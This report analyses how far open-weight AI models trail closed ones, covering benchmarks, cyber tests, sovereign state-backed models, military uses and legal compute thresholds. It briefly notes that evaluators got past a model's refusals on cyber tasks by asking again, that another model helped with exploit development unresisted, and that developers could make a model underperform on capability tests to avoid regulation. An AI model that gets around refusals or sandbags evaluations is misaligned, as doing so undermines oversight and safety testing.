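AISI summarises these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The new range fits only GLM-5.2. On the network, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't among the best models at cyber tasks even when it was new, so V4 Pro's lag there must be longer than seven months. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer tests of this kind.

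It also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. Those results don't predict whether open models will match the jump in cyber ability that AISI saw in April 2026 in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and put it about eight months behind. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, whereas Epoch AI compares open models with closed ones, so their averages describe different groups. Its method comes from the statistics of school exams. Each model i has an ability θ_i, each task j has a difficulty δ_j, and the chance of success is:

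p_ij = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − δ_j)))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties from all the results at once, giving each field equal weight. It then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93% of the time if V4 Pro solves it half the time.

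In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matches Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which implies a lag of only two months. CAISI committed to its nine tests before seeing any results. Two of them are held out, meaning developers can't see the questions in advance.

| Test | Held out | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | no | 97% | 92% | 100% |
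| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | no | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | no | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | no | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | yes | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench) | yes | 44% | 60% | 78% |

V4 Pro is close to Opus 4.6 on the first three tests and 14 to 17 points behind on the others. Open models can also score badly because of setup errors, so CAISI first checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond.

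The two institutes have since tested Kimi K3 together. The Decoder reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks. In one test, models had to develop exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and K3 failed at the hardest levels. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists an October 2026 cyber estimate that puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

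### What happens when the test changes

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks language models, combines about ten tests into its Intelligence Index. During 2026 it changed many of the tests and gave more weight to those with undisclosed questions or answers. Scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable, but each version gives a useful measure of the gap between the leaders and the followers.

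| Date and version | Best closed model | Best open model | Gap | Weight of undisclosed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026, v4.0 | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, 54 | 6 | – |
| July 2026, v4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, about 57 | 3 | 20% |
| September 2026, v4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 53 | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, between 42 and 47 | 6 to 11 | 45% |
| October 2026, v5 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 12 | 60% |

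The April scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). For July, the three-point gap comes from Artificial Analysis (2026) and Fable 5's score from yaroslavvb's June data. The v5 scores are second-hand, from IT之家's Chinese news report *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* confirms v5's tests and their weights. Undisclosed tests make up 60% of the total weight if they include FrontierCode 2.0, a new programming test.

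IT之家 writes that the gap grew from 3 points on v4.3 to 12 on v5. Artificial Analysis's launch post for v4.3 doesn't support the 3-point figure. It ranks GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 above an open model with 42 points, but neither is among the six leading models, which are all closed and score at least 47. IT之家 may have confused v4.3 with v4.1 or used a v4.3 score for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in October.

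The 12-point gap also depends on counting K3.1 Pro as open. Moonshot had promised to release its weights by 4 November but hadn't done so when v5 appeared. The best models already available to download, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 32, which makes the gap 26 points. GLM-5.3 scored at least ten points lower on v5 than on the previous version.

One possible cause is contamination. If a test is public, its questions can end up in the training data, or a developer can tune a model until it does well on them. Either way, the score rises more than the model's general ability. Artificial Analysis (2026) said it added private tests in v4.2 partly to prevent such gaming. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models tune harder for public benchmarks, which would explain why their models lose more on private ones.

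But the gaps on individual tests aren't consistently wider when the test is private. One of the widest gaps on v5 is on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions that Artificial Analysis lists as not private. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it and Kimi K3.1 Pro 37%. CAISI's hacking test isn't held out either, and V4 Pro was as far behind there as on PortBench. On the private AutomationBench-AA, which tests office workflows, GLM-5.3 scored 62.2%, not far behind GPT-6 Astra's 68.5%. On FrontierCode 2.0, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% and beat Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

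The difficulty of the tests probably explains a good part of the change. A test can hardly show a gap when every strong model scores above 90%, which is why Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond. The replacement tests are harder, and some have stricter marking. In FrontierCode 2.0, a single serious fault in the code reduces the task's score to zero, which lowers the scores of models that get most things right but make occasional mistakes.

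To separate the two causes, somebody would have to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty as a public test, keep them secret and see how far each model's score drops. A larger drop for open models would point to contamination. The change from v4.3 to v5 can't separate the causes, because Artificial Analysis changed the secrecy, difficulty and subject matter at the same time.

### What a lag leaves out

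A lag is measured from the leader's public release, so it leaves out models that a company uses only internally or gives to a few customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers after the model found 81 unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox. An open model could match every publicly available model and still be well behind one like GPT-6 Cyber.

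A score also depends on how much computation the model may use to answer. According to IT之家, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 23 points higher on v5 at its highest effort setting than at its lowest, and the cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. The 23-point gain is nearly twice the 12-point gap to Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The followers' models are often cheaper to use. At list prices, one of AISI's network attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so some 70 attempts with V4 Pro cost as much as one with Opus 4.5. But running a large open model on one's own hardware can take many chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, whose configuration for Kimi K3 lists 64 or more. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of Mozilla's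 chart, and the best for a single GPU scored 23 points below. The lag is therefore longer than the published figure for someone with only one server.

Lag estimates are a poor guide to reliability on long tasks. METR, a research nonprofit, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Mozilla fitted curves to METR's data and found open models 4.4 months behind. But the lag may be different for a company that needs a job done correctly 95% of the time. Average scores also hide unreliability. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% on AutomationBench-AA, which gives credit for partly finished work, but it completed only 41.6% of the workflows in full without breaking a rule.

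Safeguards on closed models make the lag matter less to an attacker, who may find an open model from six months behind the frontier more useful than a newer one that refuses. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users and ban them, but nobody can do that for copies of open weights on other people's machines. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with exploit development without resistance.

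### Drawing level, or staying level by following

Mozilla's figures are the best evidence that the followers will soon catch up. The length of task that open models can handle doubled every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models' 4.4-month lag equals 0.8 doublings, and they recover 0.075 doublings a month, so they would catch up in about eleven months, in the summer of 2027. AISI's cyber results also point to a narrowing gap. However, Mozilla's chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy for open models. A modest error in either doubling time would also change the catch-up date a lot.

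Followers may instead stay close because they copy what the leaders have already shown to work, partly by distillation. If so, they would catch up whenever the leaders slow down and fall further behind when the leaders find something new.

Something like this happened in 2024. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, gives DeepSeek-V3 a composite score of 94.1 in December of that year, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o, and describes this as the first time the gap closed. It says the frontier had hardly moved beyond GPT-4 because OpenAI had been making its models cheaper and faster while working on reasoning models. On Epoch AI's ECI, DeepSeek-V3 even scored higher than the November version of GPT-4o, 133 to 129. Five weeks after DeepSeek-V3 came out, OpenAI released o3-mini, a reasoning model that scored 142.

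Both readings predict that a follower will reach today's best scores within months, so more results of that kind won't decide between them. An open model reaching a new level first on several held-out tests would be stronger evidence. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%, is a weak sign of this, since the test is public and covers one kind of work. A long pause by the leading companies would also provide evidence. If followers kept improving at the same pace and went well past the leaders, they could hardly be relying on the leaders' discoveries.

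The April 2026 jump in cyber ability can already be used to test whether open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months. If they do, they should have matched Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 between August and November. Epoch AI estimated on 16 October that GLM-5.3, the best open model, matched closed models from mid-April at the latest, so it had at most just reached the level of the April jump.

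## Telling which governments build models and which obtain them

A government can announce a "national" model that its own scientists trained, that it paid a company to train, or that somebody adapted from a download. Four questions help tell these cases apart:

- Who employs the researchers? The employer keeps the know-how to train the next model.
- Who pays for the training compute? The payer can stop or repeat the work.
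- Who holds the weights? The holder can run the model after a contract ends.
- Who decides on release? That shows who is really in charge.

A sovereign model is one that a government builds, funds or commissions to avoid depending on foreign developers. Most cases fit one of six arrangements.

| Arrangement | Researchers' employer | Who pays for training | Who holds the weights | Who decides on release | Example |
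|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laboratory | a government body | the government | the laboratory | the laboratory or its ministry | Falcon 180B (UAE) |
| State-owned company | the company | the company | the company | its management | Metabrain (Saudi Arabia) |
| State-funded consortium | universities and partners | mostly public computing centres | the consortium | the consortium | BLOOM, Apertus |
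| Commissioned national champion | a private company | company and government | usually the company | the company, within the programme's rules | A.X K1 (South Korea) |
| Purchase | a vendor | the vendor | usually the vendor | the vendor | the Pentagon's contracts |
| Download | an outside developer | the outside developer | anyone, including the government | the outside developer | Chinese military work with Llama |

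### China's state-backed laboratories

Three government-sponsored laboratories had a large part in China's early models, according to Ding and Xiao.

| Laboratory | Founded | Sponsors | Large models it worked on by 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAAI | November 2018, Beijing | Ministry of Science and Technology, Beijing's city government and Party committee | Wu Dao, CogView, BaGuaLu, GLM-130B |
| Zhejiang Lab | September 2017, Hangzhou | Zhejiang province, Zhejiang University, Alibaba | BaGuaLu |
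| Peng Cheng Lab | March 2018, Shenzhen | a provincial-level government | PanGu-α, ERNIE 3.0 Titan |

Chinese governments traditionally financed research through grants from the National Natural Science Foundation. Ding and Xiao see the laboratories as a shift towards "big science", in which the state brings researchers, companies and machines together in one institution and often pays for the model or builds it directly. Their survey lists the sponsors but gives no budgets, so it doesn't show how much public money went into any one model.

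The answers to the four questions differ for each laboratory. BAAI had only about 100 employees in 2023, and most of the Wu Dao researchers came from Tsinghua and other universities. These universities are public, so the state still paid many of the salaries, but BAAI didn't keep most of the know-how. It provided computing power for CPM-2 and other models, and announced the results under its own name. BAAI was therefore more like the organiser of a consortium than a laboratory that builds models by itself.

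Peng Cheng Lab mainly supplied computing power for ERNIE 3.0 Titan. Baidu's researchers designed the model and trained it partly on their own Nvidia GPUs and partly on the lab's Huawei chips, and Baidu didn't release the weights. Titan is therefore better described as a Baidu model that the state helped pay for than as a state model. Zhejiang Lab was one of four partners behind BaGuaLu, which ran on a public supercomputer in Wuxi.

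State-owned companies give governments another way to build models. China Telecom's AI institute released TeleChat2-115B in September 2024 and said it had trained the model on 10 trillion tokens, using only Chinese chips. By the 6 × N × D rule, the training took 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about 20 times GPT-3's compute and far more than anyone has documented for a model from the three laboratories.

### Can a state laboratory do it alone?

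Cottier judged in a 2022 study for Rethink Priorities that no state laboratory had developed a GPT-3-like model by itself. The Chinese record fits that judgement. In Ding and Xiao's list of 26 models, BAAI is the sole developer of only two, an image generator and an Arabic language model. It developed all of its well-known large models with partners.

Zidong Taichu, a model for images, text and audio with 100 billion parameters, is harder to place. The only developer listed is the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body. A dense model of that size needs 167 billion training tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP, but the list gives neither the training time nor the compute for Zidong Taichu. The model probably doesn't meet Cottier's definition anyway, because that covers only models trained to predict text.

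Later cases give much less support to the idea that a state laboratory needs a company. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) describes itself as part of the Abu Dhabi government's research council. Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023) report in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* that TII used 2,800 petaFLOP/s-days (2.4 × 10^23 FLOP) for Falcon-40B and 43,500 (3.8 × 10^24 FLOP) for Falcon-180B. Both are therefore GPT-3-class models, and Falcon-180B took twelve times as much compute as GPT-3. The rule gives nearly the same figures.

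TII, a government body, led the project, paid for it and released the weights, but it relied on outside researchers and hardware. An earlier paper on Falcon's training data, *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, lists several of the same researchers as employees of LightOn, a French company. TII also trained the models on up to 4,096 A100 GPUs that it rented from Amazon's cloud service.

Switzerland's Apertus is a cleaner counterexample. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre on a public machine and released it in September 2025. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the rule. Cottier's judgement may well have been right for 2020 to 2022, but anyone who relies on it now will underestimate what public institutions can do, probably mainly because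 training has become cheaper. At the rate DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, GPT-3's compute would have cost about half a million dollars in 2024, which a university can afford.

### The United Arab Emirates

TII began writing its training software in August 2022 and started training the Falcon models that December. Almazrouei and colleagues report that Falcon-180B came close to Google's PaLM-2 Large, and on that basis they rank it among the three best language models, alongside PaLM-2 Large and GPT-4. That ranking relies largely on TII's own tests, and the comparison with GPT-4 covers only a limited set of tasks. Compute is easier to compare, and Falcon-180B used about a sixth as much as GPT-4, the model trained with the most compute at the time. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took roughly 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Falcon-180B therefore counts as frontier-scale if the cut-off is a tenth of the largest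 model's compute, but not if it is a third.

The country's later flagship models come from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which Abu Dhabi's government founded. These models, named K2, are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a dense 70-billion-parameter model trained on about 12 trillion tokens, which comes to 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The university's institute is the only organisation on the title page.

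In January 2026 the university launched a reasoning model built on K2-V2, together with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, and the American chip company Cerebras. The university described the model as fully sovereign and trained only on data that the institute had curated, according to the Emirati state news agency WAM's *Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence launches second edition* (2026). The institute didn't create all of the data it curated. *K2-V2* reports that its pre-training text included roughly 950 billion words of questions and answers that the team had generated with a model from the French company Mistral. For the reasoning model, the university also took science questions from Nemotron, a collection published by Nvidia.

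None of this makes the model less useful, and the university can run it without anyone's permission. But "sovereign" here means control over the finished model, not independence from foreign technology.

The next family, K2-Horizon, came out in September 2026. WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026) describes six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters and lists the institute's offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. The three mid-sized dense models in *K2-Horizon* use the depth, width and attention layout of Alibaba's Qwen3, and the two sparse models follow a published DeepSeek design. The weights still belong to Abu Dhabi, despite the institute's overseas offices and its use of Chinese designs.

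The largest K2-Horizon model has more than five times as many parameters as K2-V2 but took less than half the training compute. It is sparse, with 23.6 billion parameters active per token, and trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, followed by another 1.9 trillion of more carefully chosen text:

6 × (23.6 × 10^9) × (17.0 × 10^12) ≈ 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP

The family's dense model, which has 32 billion parameters, took more compute. Training it on 22 trillion tokens used 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, not counting any later training. The family's biggest training run therefore produced a model with less than a tenth as many parameters as the larger one.

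The flagship does well for its compute in the university's own tests. *K2-Horizon* compares it with four open models, GLM-5.2, MiniMax M3, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling, and ranks it first or second on most tests of coding and multi-step tasks. It scored 65.3 on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of using software tools, ahead of all four. It was weakest on expert-level science. The comparison leaves out Kimi K3, which had been available to download since July, so the results show that the flagship is competitive with other open models but not that it is the best of them.

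The project published an unusual amount of material, including 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), the logs and the code. Combs (2026) notes in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models* that the UAE is also working with Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. A government can evidently build models and buy them at the same time, and K2's existence doesn't show that Emirati ministries rely on it.

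### Saudi Aramco's Metabrain

The claim for Saudi Arabia is bigger than any from the UAE, and much harder to check. Aramco, an oil company that the Saudi state mostly owns, announced Metabrain in March 2024, giving its size as 250 billion parameters and its training data as 7 trillion items. If those items are tokens and the model is dense, the rule gives 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which explains Epoch AI's low-precision estimate of 1.1 × 10^25. That would be about a fifth of the compute of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model Epoch AI lists from before that date, so Metabrain would count as frontier-scale by the same lenient cut-off as Falcon-180B.

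The press reports disagree about the data. AGBI's *Aramco launches world’s first industrial AI model* (2024) describes 7 trillion "data points" that the company gathered over its 90-year history, while Middle East AI News' *World's largest industrial LLM revealed!* describes 7 trillion tokens of public and internal data. The difference matters because data points include readings from pumps and wells, which don't train a language model the way text does. The second version is more plausible, since Aramco's own archives could hardly contain trillions of tokens of ordinary prose, but it still rests only on the company's word.

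In 2025, Aramco's head of technology, Ahmad Al-Khowaiter, told a conference in Riyadh that the model then serving the business had 70 billion parameters, according to Oil Review Middle East's *How Aramco is driving AI on an industrial scale*. Training a model of that size on 7 trillion tokens would take 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the 10^25 threshold. Aramco had promised a version with a trillion parameters by the end of 2024, but Middle East AI News' *Aramco training over 6000 AI developers* (2025) reports that it was still in development.

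There may be an innocent explanation, since a company can train a large model and then use a smaller one because it is cheaper to run. But Aramco hasn't released weights or a technical paper, so outsiders can't tell whether the 70-billion-parameter model came from the 250-billion one, a separate training run or another developer's open weights. Saudi Arabia's place among the countries with a model above 10^25 FLOP therefore depends on two round numbers from a launch event, much as the early reputation of Wu Dao 2.0 did.

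### Europe and Asia

Other governments have mostly supported consortia or companies they chose. France gave BLOOM computing time on the public supercomputer Jean Zay. Switzerland's public research institutions committed over 10 million GPU-hours and about 20 million francs to the initiative behind Apertus. Germany's economics ministry put about €14 million into OpenGPT-X, a consortium led by the Fraunhofer research institutes. The consortium's Teuken-7B trained on 4 trillion tokens in the official European languages, which makes it a GPT-3-class model by compute despite its small size.

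Japan's economics ministry pays for computation through a programme called GENIAC. One result is LLM-jp-3 172B, which the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo released in December 2024 after training it on 2.1 trillion tokens. A year later, Japanese newspapers reported that the ministry was planning to provide about 1 trillion yen over five years for a new company that would build a domestic model with a trillion parameters.

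India approved 103.7 billion rupees, about $1.25 billion, for its IndiaAI Mission in 2024. The money covers chips, data and training courses as well as models. The government chose the start-up Sarvam to build a national model and gave it subsidised access to GPUs. Sarvam presented a 105-billion-parameter model in February 2026, which is well below the frontier. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in training would take 16 trillion tokens even if the model used every parameter on every token, and many times more because it is sparse.

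South Korea set up its programme as a competition. In August 2025, the science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI, and planned to eliminate some at each stage until two remained. The government had pledged about 530 billion won, or $390 million. It provides GPUs, data and help with hiring, but the teams employ the researchers and develop the models, so this is the clearest case of a government commissioning national champions.

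The competition also forced officials to define what counts as a domestic model. In January 2026, the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud, one of the country's most experienced developers, because its entry used trained weights from Alibaba's Qwen to process images. Another contestant, Upstage, was publicly accused of deriving its model from Zhipu's GLM and responded by showing its training records. The ministry's test is stricter than the one most governments apply. An official who wants to know whether a contractor trained a model from scratch should ask for the training logs and early checkpoints, which are hard to fake and which a company that only adapted a downloaded model doesn't have.

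The next table compares the training compute of models for which there are enough figures to estimate it. The last column divides each model's compute by that of the largest model then known, using PaLM for 2022, GPT-4 for 2023, Gemini 1.0 Ultra for 2024 and Grok-3 from 2025 on. Developers have probably trained larger models since Grok-3, so the latest entries are likely even further behind than the table shows.

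| Model | Release | Arrangement | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the largest known model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (France and partners) | July 2022 | consortium | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1/7 |
| Falcon-180B (UAE) | September 2023 | state laboratory | 3.8 × 10^24 | 1/6 |
| Metabrain (Saudi Arabia) | March 2024 | state-owned company | 1.1 × 10^25, unverified | 1/5 |
| TeleChat2-115B (China) | September 2024 | state-owned company | 6.9 × 10^24 | 1/7 |
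| Teuken-7B (Germany) | November 2024 | consortium | 1.7 × 10^23 | 1/300 |
| LLM-jp-3 172B (Japan) | December 2024 | consortium | 2.2 × 10^24 | 1/23 |
| Apertus-70B (Switzerland) | September 2025 | consortium | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1/70 |
| K2-V2 (UAE) | December 2025 | public university | 5.1 × 10^24 | 1/90 |
| A.X K1 (South Korea) | January 2026 | national champion | 2.0 × 10^24 | 1/230 |
| K2-Horizon, largest version (UAE) | September 2026 | public university | 2.4 × 10^24 | 1/190 |

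With a cut-off of a factor of ten, four models in the table count as frontier-scale, and all date from 2024 or earlier. The models from 2025 and 2026 used 70 to 230 times less training compute than Grok-3. The gap widened because the leading companies increased their compute more than twentyfold between GPT-4 and Grok-3, not because state-backed projects became worse at training models. Most of the state-backed models in the table from 2023 on used between 2 and 7 × 10^24 FLOP, with no upward trend.

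### Military use

Defence ministries rarely train large models themselves, as far as public records show. The United States mostly buys access. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon's AI office awarded contracts to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. In December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform for its staff that started with Google's Gemini.

A dispute in early 2026 showed that a vendor can limit how a government uses its model. Anthropic would not allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on access for all lawful purposes. At the end of February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. Anthropic could set conditions because it controlled the model, and the government could respond because it was a large customer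 with other suppliers. A smaller country would have faced the same conditions without the leverage to respond.

American forces can also use open weights. Meta changed its policy in November 2024 to let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama, and Scale AI adapted it into a version called Defense Llama. In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral. The ministry buys the models rather than building them, but they run on infrastructure that France controls, so no foreign provider can switch the service off.

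The evidence on China comes largely from research papers, patents and procurement notices. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with ties to the People's Liberation Army, some at its Academy of Military Science, had adapted a Llama model with 13 billion parameters into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce it. The model was also old, as Meta pointed out, and Chinese developers had better ones by then.

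In October 2025, Reuters found that about a dozen army procurement notices from that year mentioned DeepSeek and only one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's model. A US official told Reuters in June that DeepSeek was willingly supporting China's military and that procurement records mentioned the company more than 150 times.

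These records are good evidence that Chinese units want to use DeepSeek's models, but a notice doesn't prove that anyone delivered a working system. They are weak evidence about DeepSeek's intentions, because the weights are public and a contractor can put the model into a military product without the company's help or knowledge. The claim that DeepSeek actively cooperates would need other evidence, such as contracts or payments, and the official didn't present any publicly.

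### The trade listings of Zhipu and BAAI

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department added Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries to its Entity List, which bars companies from exporting American technology to listed organisations without a licence. The department said Zhipu and the subsidiaries advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and wouldn't substantially affect its business, since it had mastered the core technology itself.

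The department added BAAI in March 2025, alleging that it developed AI technology for military purposes. BAAI said it was shocked that Washington had listed a private non-profit research institution, called the decision baseless and asked for its withdrawal.

BAAI may have the legal form of a private non-profit, but its sponsors include a national ministry and the city of Beijing, so "private" doesn't accurately describe its funding. Government sponsorship doesn't prove military work, however. The Commerce Department's notices state conclusions without the underlying evidence, so outsiders can't check either side's version. Ding and Xiao discuss BAAI's civilian research and its nationalist rhetoric, and nothing in their account of the institute points to weapons or intelligence projects. But they weren't looking for such projects, and their survey stops in early 2023.

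The listings make it harder for Zhipu to buy American chips, but they don't prevent anyone from downloading its models. Zhipu was still among the leading open developers in September 2026, twenty months after its listing.

### Is a sovereign model worth the money?

The best argument for a sovereign model is continuity, because a foreign provider can raise its prices, change its rules or leave the market. Chinese users lacked access early on, when OpenAI didn't offer GPT-3 in China. A BAAI expert quoted by Ding and Xiao warned that if language models became a strategic resource, such restrictions could amount to a "technological blockade".

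But open weights solve most of this problem without any training. A ministry that downloads Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 can run it on its own machines indefinitely, and nobody can take it back. Developers could stop releasing such models, though, which would leave a country that only downloads them with ageing ones. A ministry also can't inspect the training data of a typical open model, so it can't easily find out whether the developer left out certain topics or planted hidden behaviour. The training data of Apertus and K2 can be inspected, and because both models are public, other governments can benefit from this without paying for a model of their own.

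Language is a good reason to build a model in only some countries. The K2-V2 team designed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, to handle Arabic as efficiently as English, so Arabic text takes less computing to process. Apertus trained on text in more than a thousand languages, including Romansh and Swiss German. Falcon was a state project in an Arabic-speaking country, but its main training collection was English web text. Where a strong open model already handles a language reasonably well, training it further on local text is likely to be cheaper than building a new model.

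Critics say governments are paying to build weaker duplicates of existing systems. The numbers in the table support the criticism about quality, but not necessarily the one about cost. At DeepSeek's reported rate, K2-V2's pre-training would have cost about $9 million. If the final run is about a quarter of all compute spending, as Cottier estimated for GPT-3 and OPT-175B, the total is around $35 million plus salaries. For a rich state, that is a modest price for a team that knows how to train a model, can judge vendors' claims and could do more in an emergency.

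Matching the leading models would cost much more. At the same rate, a training run with Grok-3's compute would cost about $780 million, twice what South Korea pledged for its entire competition, not counting the experiments beforehand. The resulting model would still be more than a year behind the leaders. A government that promises a rival to the best American or Chinese models on the budget of an Apertus or a K2 is promising something nobody has yet delivered. For everyday work in ministries, a downloaded model is usually the better choice, and spending on a sovereign model is easiest to defend as spending on skills, language and research.

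## Setting a legal threshold for capable models

A government that builds no models can still regulate the ones that others offer on its territory. Most language models don't warrant duties such as risk assessments and incident reports, so a law has to pick out the few that do. It has to do so before release, because nobody can recall the copies once a developer has put a model's weights online. The test should therefore rest on something the developer knows by then.

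### What a law could measure

| Measure | When the developer knows it | How to get around it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | at the design stage, exactly | train a smaller model on more text | how much training the model had |
| Training compute | before training, approximately | distil a stronger model, or spend more computation at use | better methods and data |
| Revenue or spending | from last year's accounts | build the model in a small separate company | the model itself |
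| Tested capability | after training | make the model underperform on the tests | abilities nobody tested |
| Number of users | after release | publish the weights, whose users nobody can count | serious harm by a few users |

A threshold based on tested capability would match the risk most closely, but test results come late and depend heavily on the choice of test. Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, so it is a good basis for exempting start-ups, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. The number of users matters for harms that grow with a model's reach, such as bad medical advice, but much less for help with a cyberattack, where one user may be enough.

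Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, favour basing the threshold on training compute. Developers can estimate it before training, it rises with capability and cost, and a cloud provider could help check it without seeing the model's design. Erben and colleagues concede that the link to capability has weakened as developers do more after pre-training. Compute also predicts a model's average score across many tasks much better than its score on any one of them, which is a drawback for a law concerned with particular dangers.

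### The laws that contain thresholds

| Rule | Status in October 2026 | Training compute | Test for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | in force | above 10^25 FLOP | none |
| EU guideline, general-purpose models | in use, not binding | above 10^23 FLOP | none |
| California's SB 53 | in force since January 2026 | above 10^26 operations | revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties |
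| New York's RAISE Act | takes effect in January 2027 | above 10^26 operations | revenue above $500 million |
| US Executive Order 14110 | revoked in January 2025 | above 10^26 operations | none |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, respect copyright and summarise their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, keeps the original threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute, above which the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk.

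The Act's articles set no numerical threshold for general-purpose models, but Recital 98, in the explanatory preamble, mentions models with at least a billion parameters. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) replace this with 10^23 FLOP, the same as the GPT-3-class threshold, for models that can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model above this threshold that can only transcribe speech is still not general-purpose.

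The Commission describes 10^23 FLOP as typical for a billion-parameter model trained on a large amount of data. Such a model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach that figure under the 6 × N × D rule, more than Moonshot used for Kimi K2. A dense model of GPT-3's size would reach it after 95 billion tokens. The compute threshold is therefore much more lenient towards small models than the recital. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP. The Commission explains that its examples below 10^23 FLOP came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it didn't consider representative of the models the Act should cover.

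A developer has to estimate a model's training compute before the main pre-training run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can use benchmark results or forecasts to argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but it can't argue that its safeguards have removed the risk. The duties apply while the Commission decides.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* first lists parameters, the size or quality of the dataset, and training compute. Annex XIII of the Act, the source of the list, also includes benchmark results and reach, with high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Act uses most of the possible measures, but only compute triggers the presumption of systemic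 risk by itself.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt its developer from all of these rules. Free and open-source models below the systemic-risk level are exempt from some documentation duties, but the European Commission doesn't count a licence as free and open-source if it requires a separate agreement for certain commercial uses. The licences for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4 both do, so neither model seems to qualify, even though Moonshot and Mistral present them as open.

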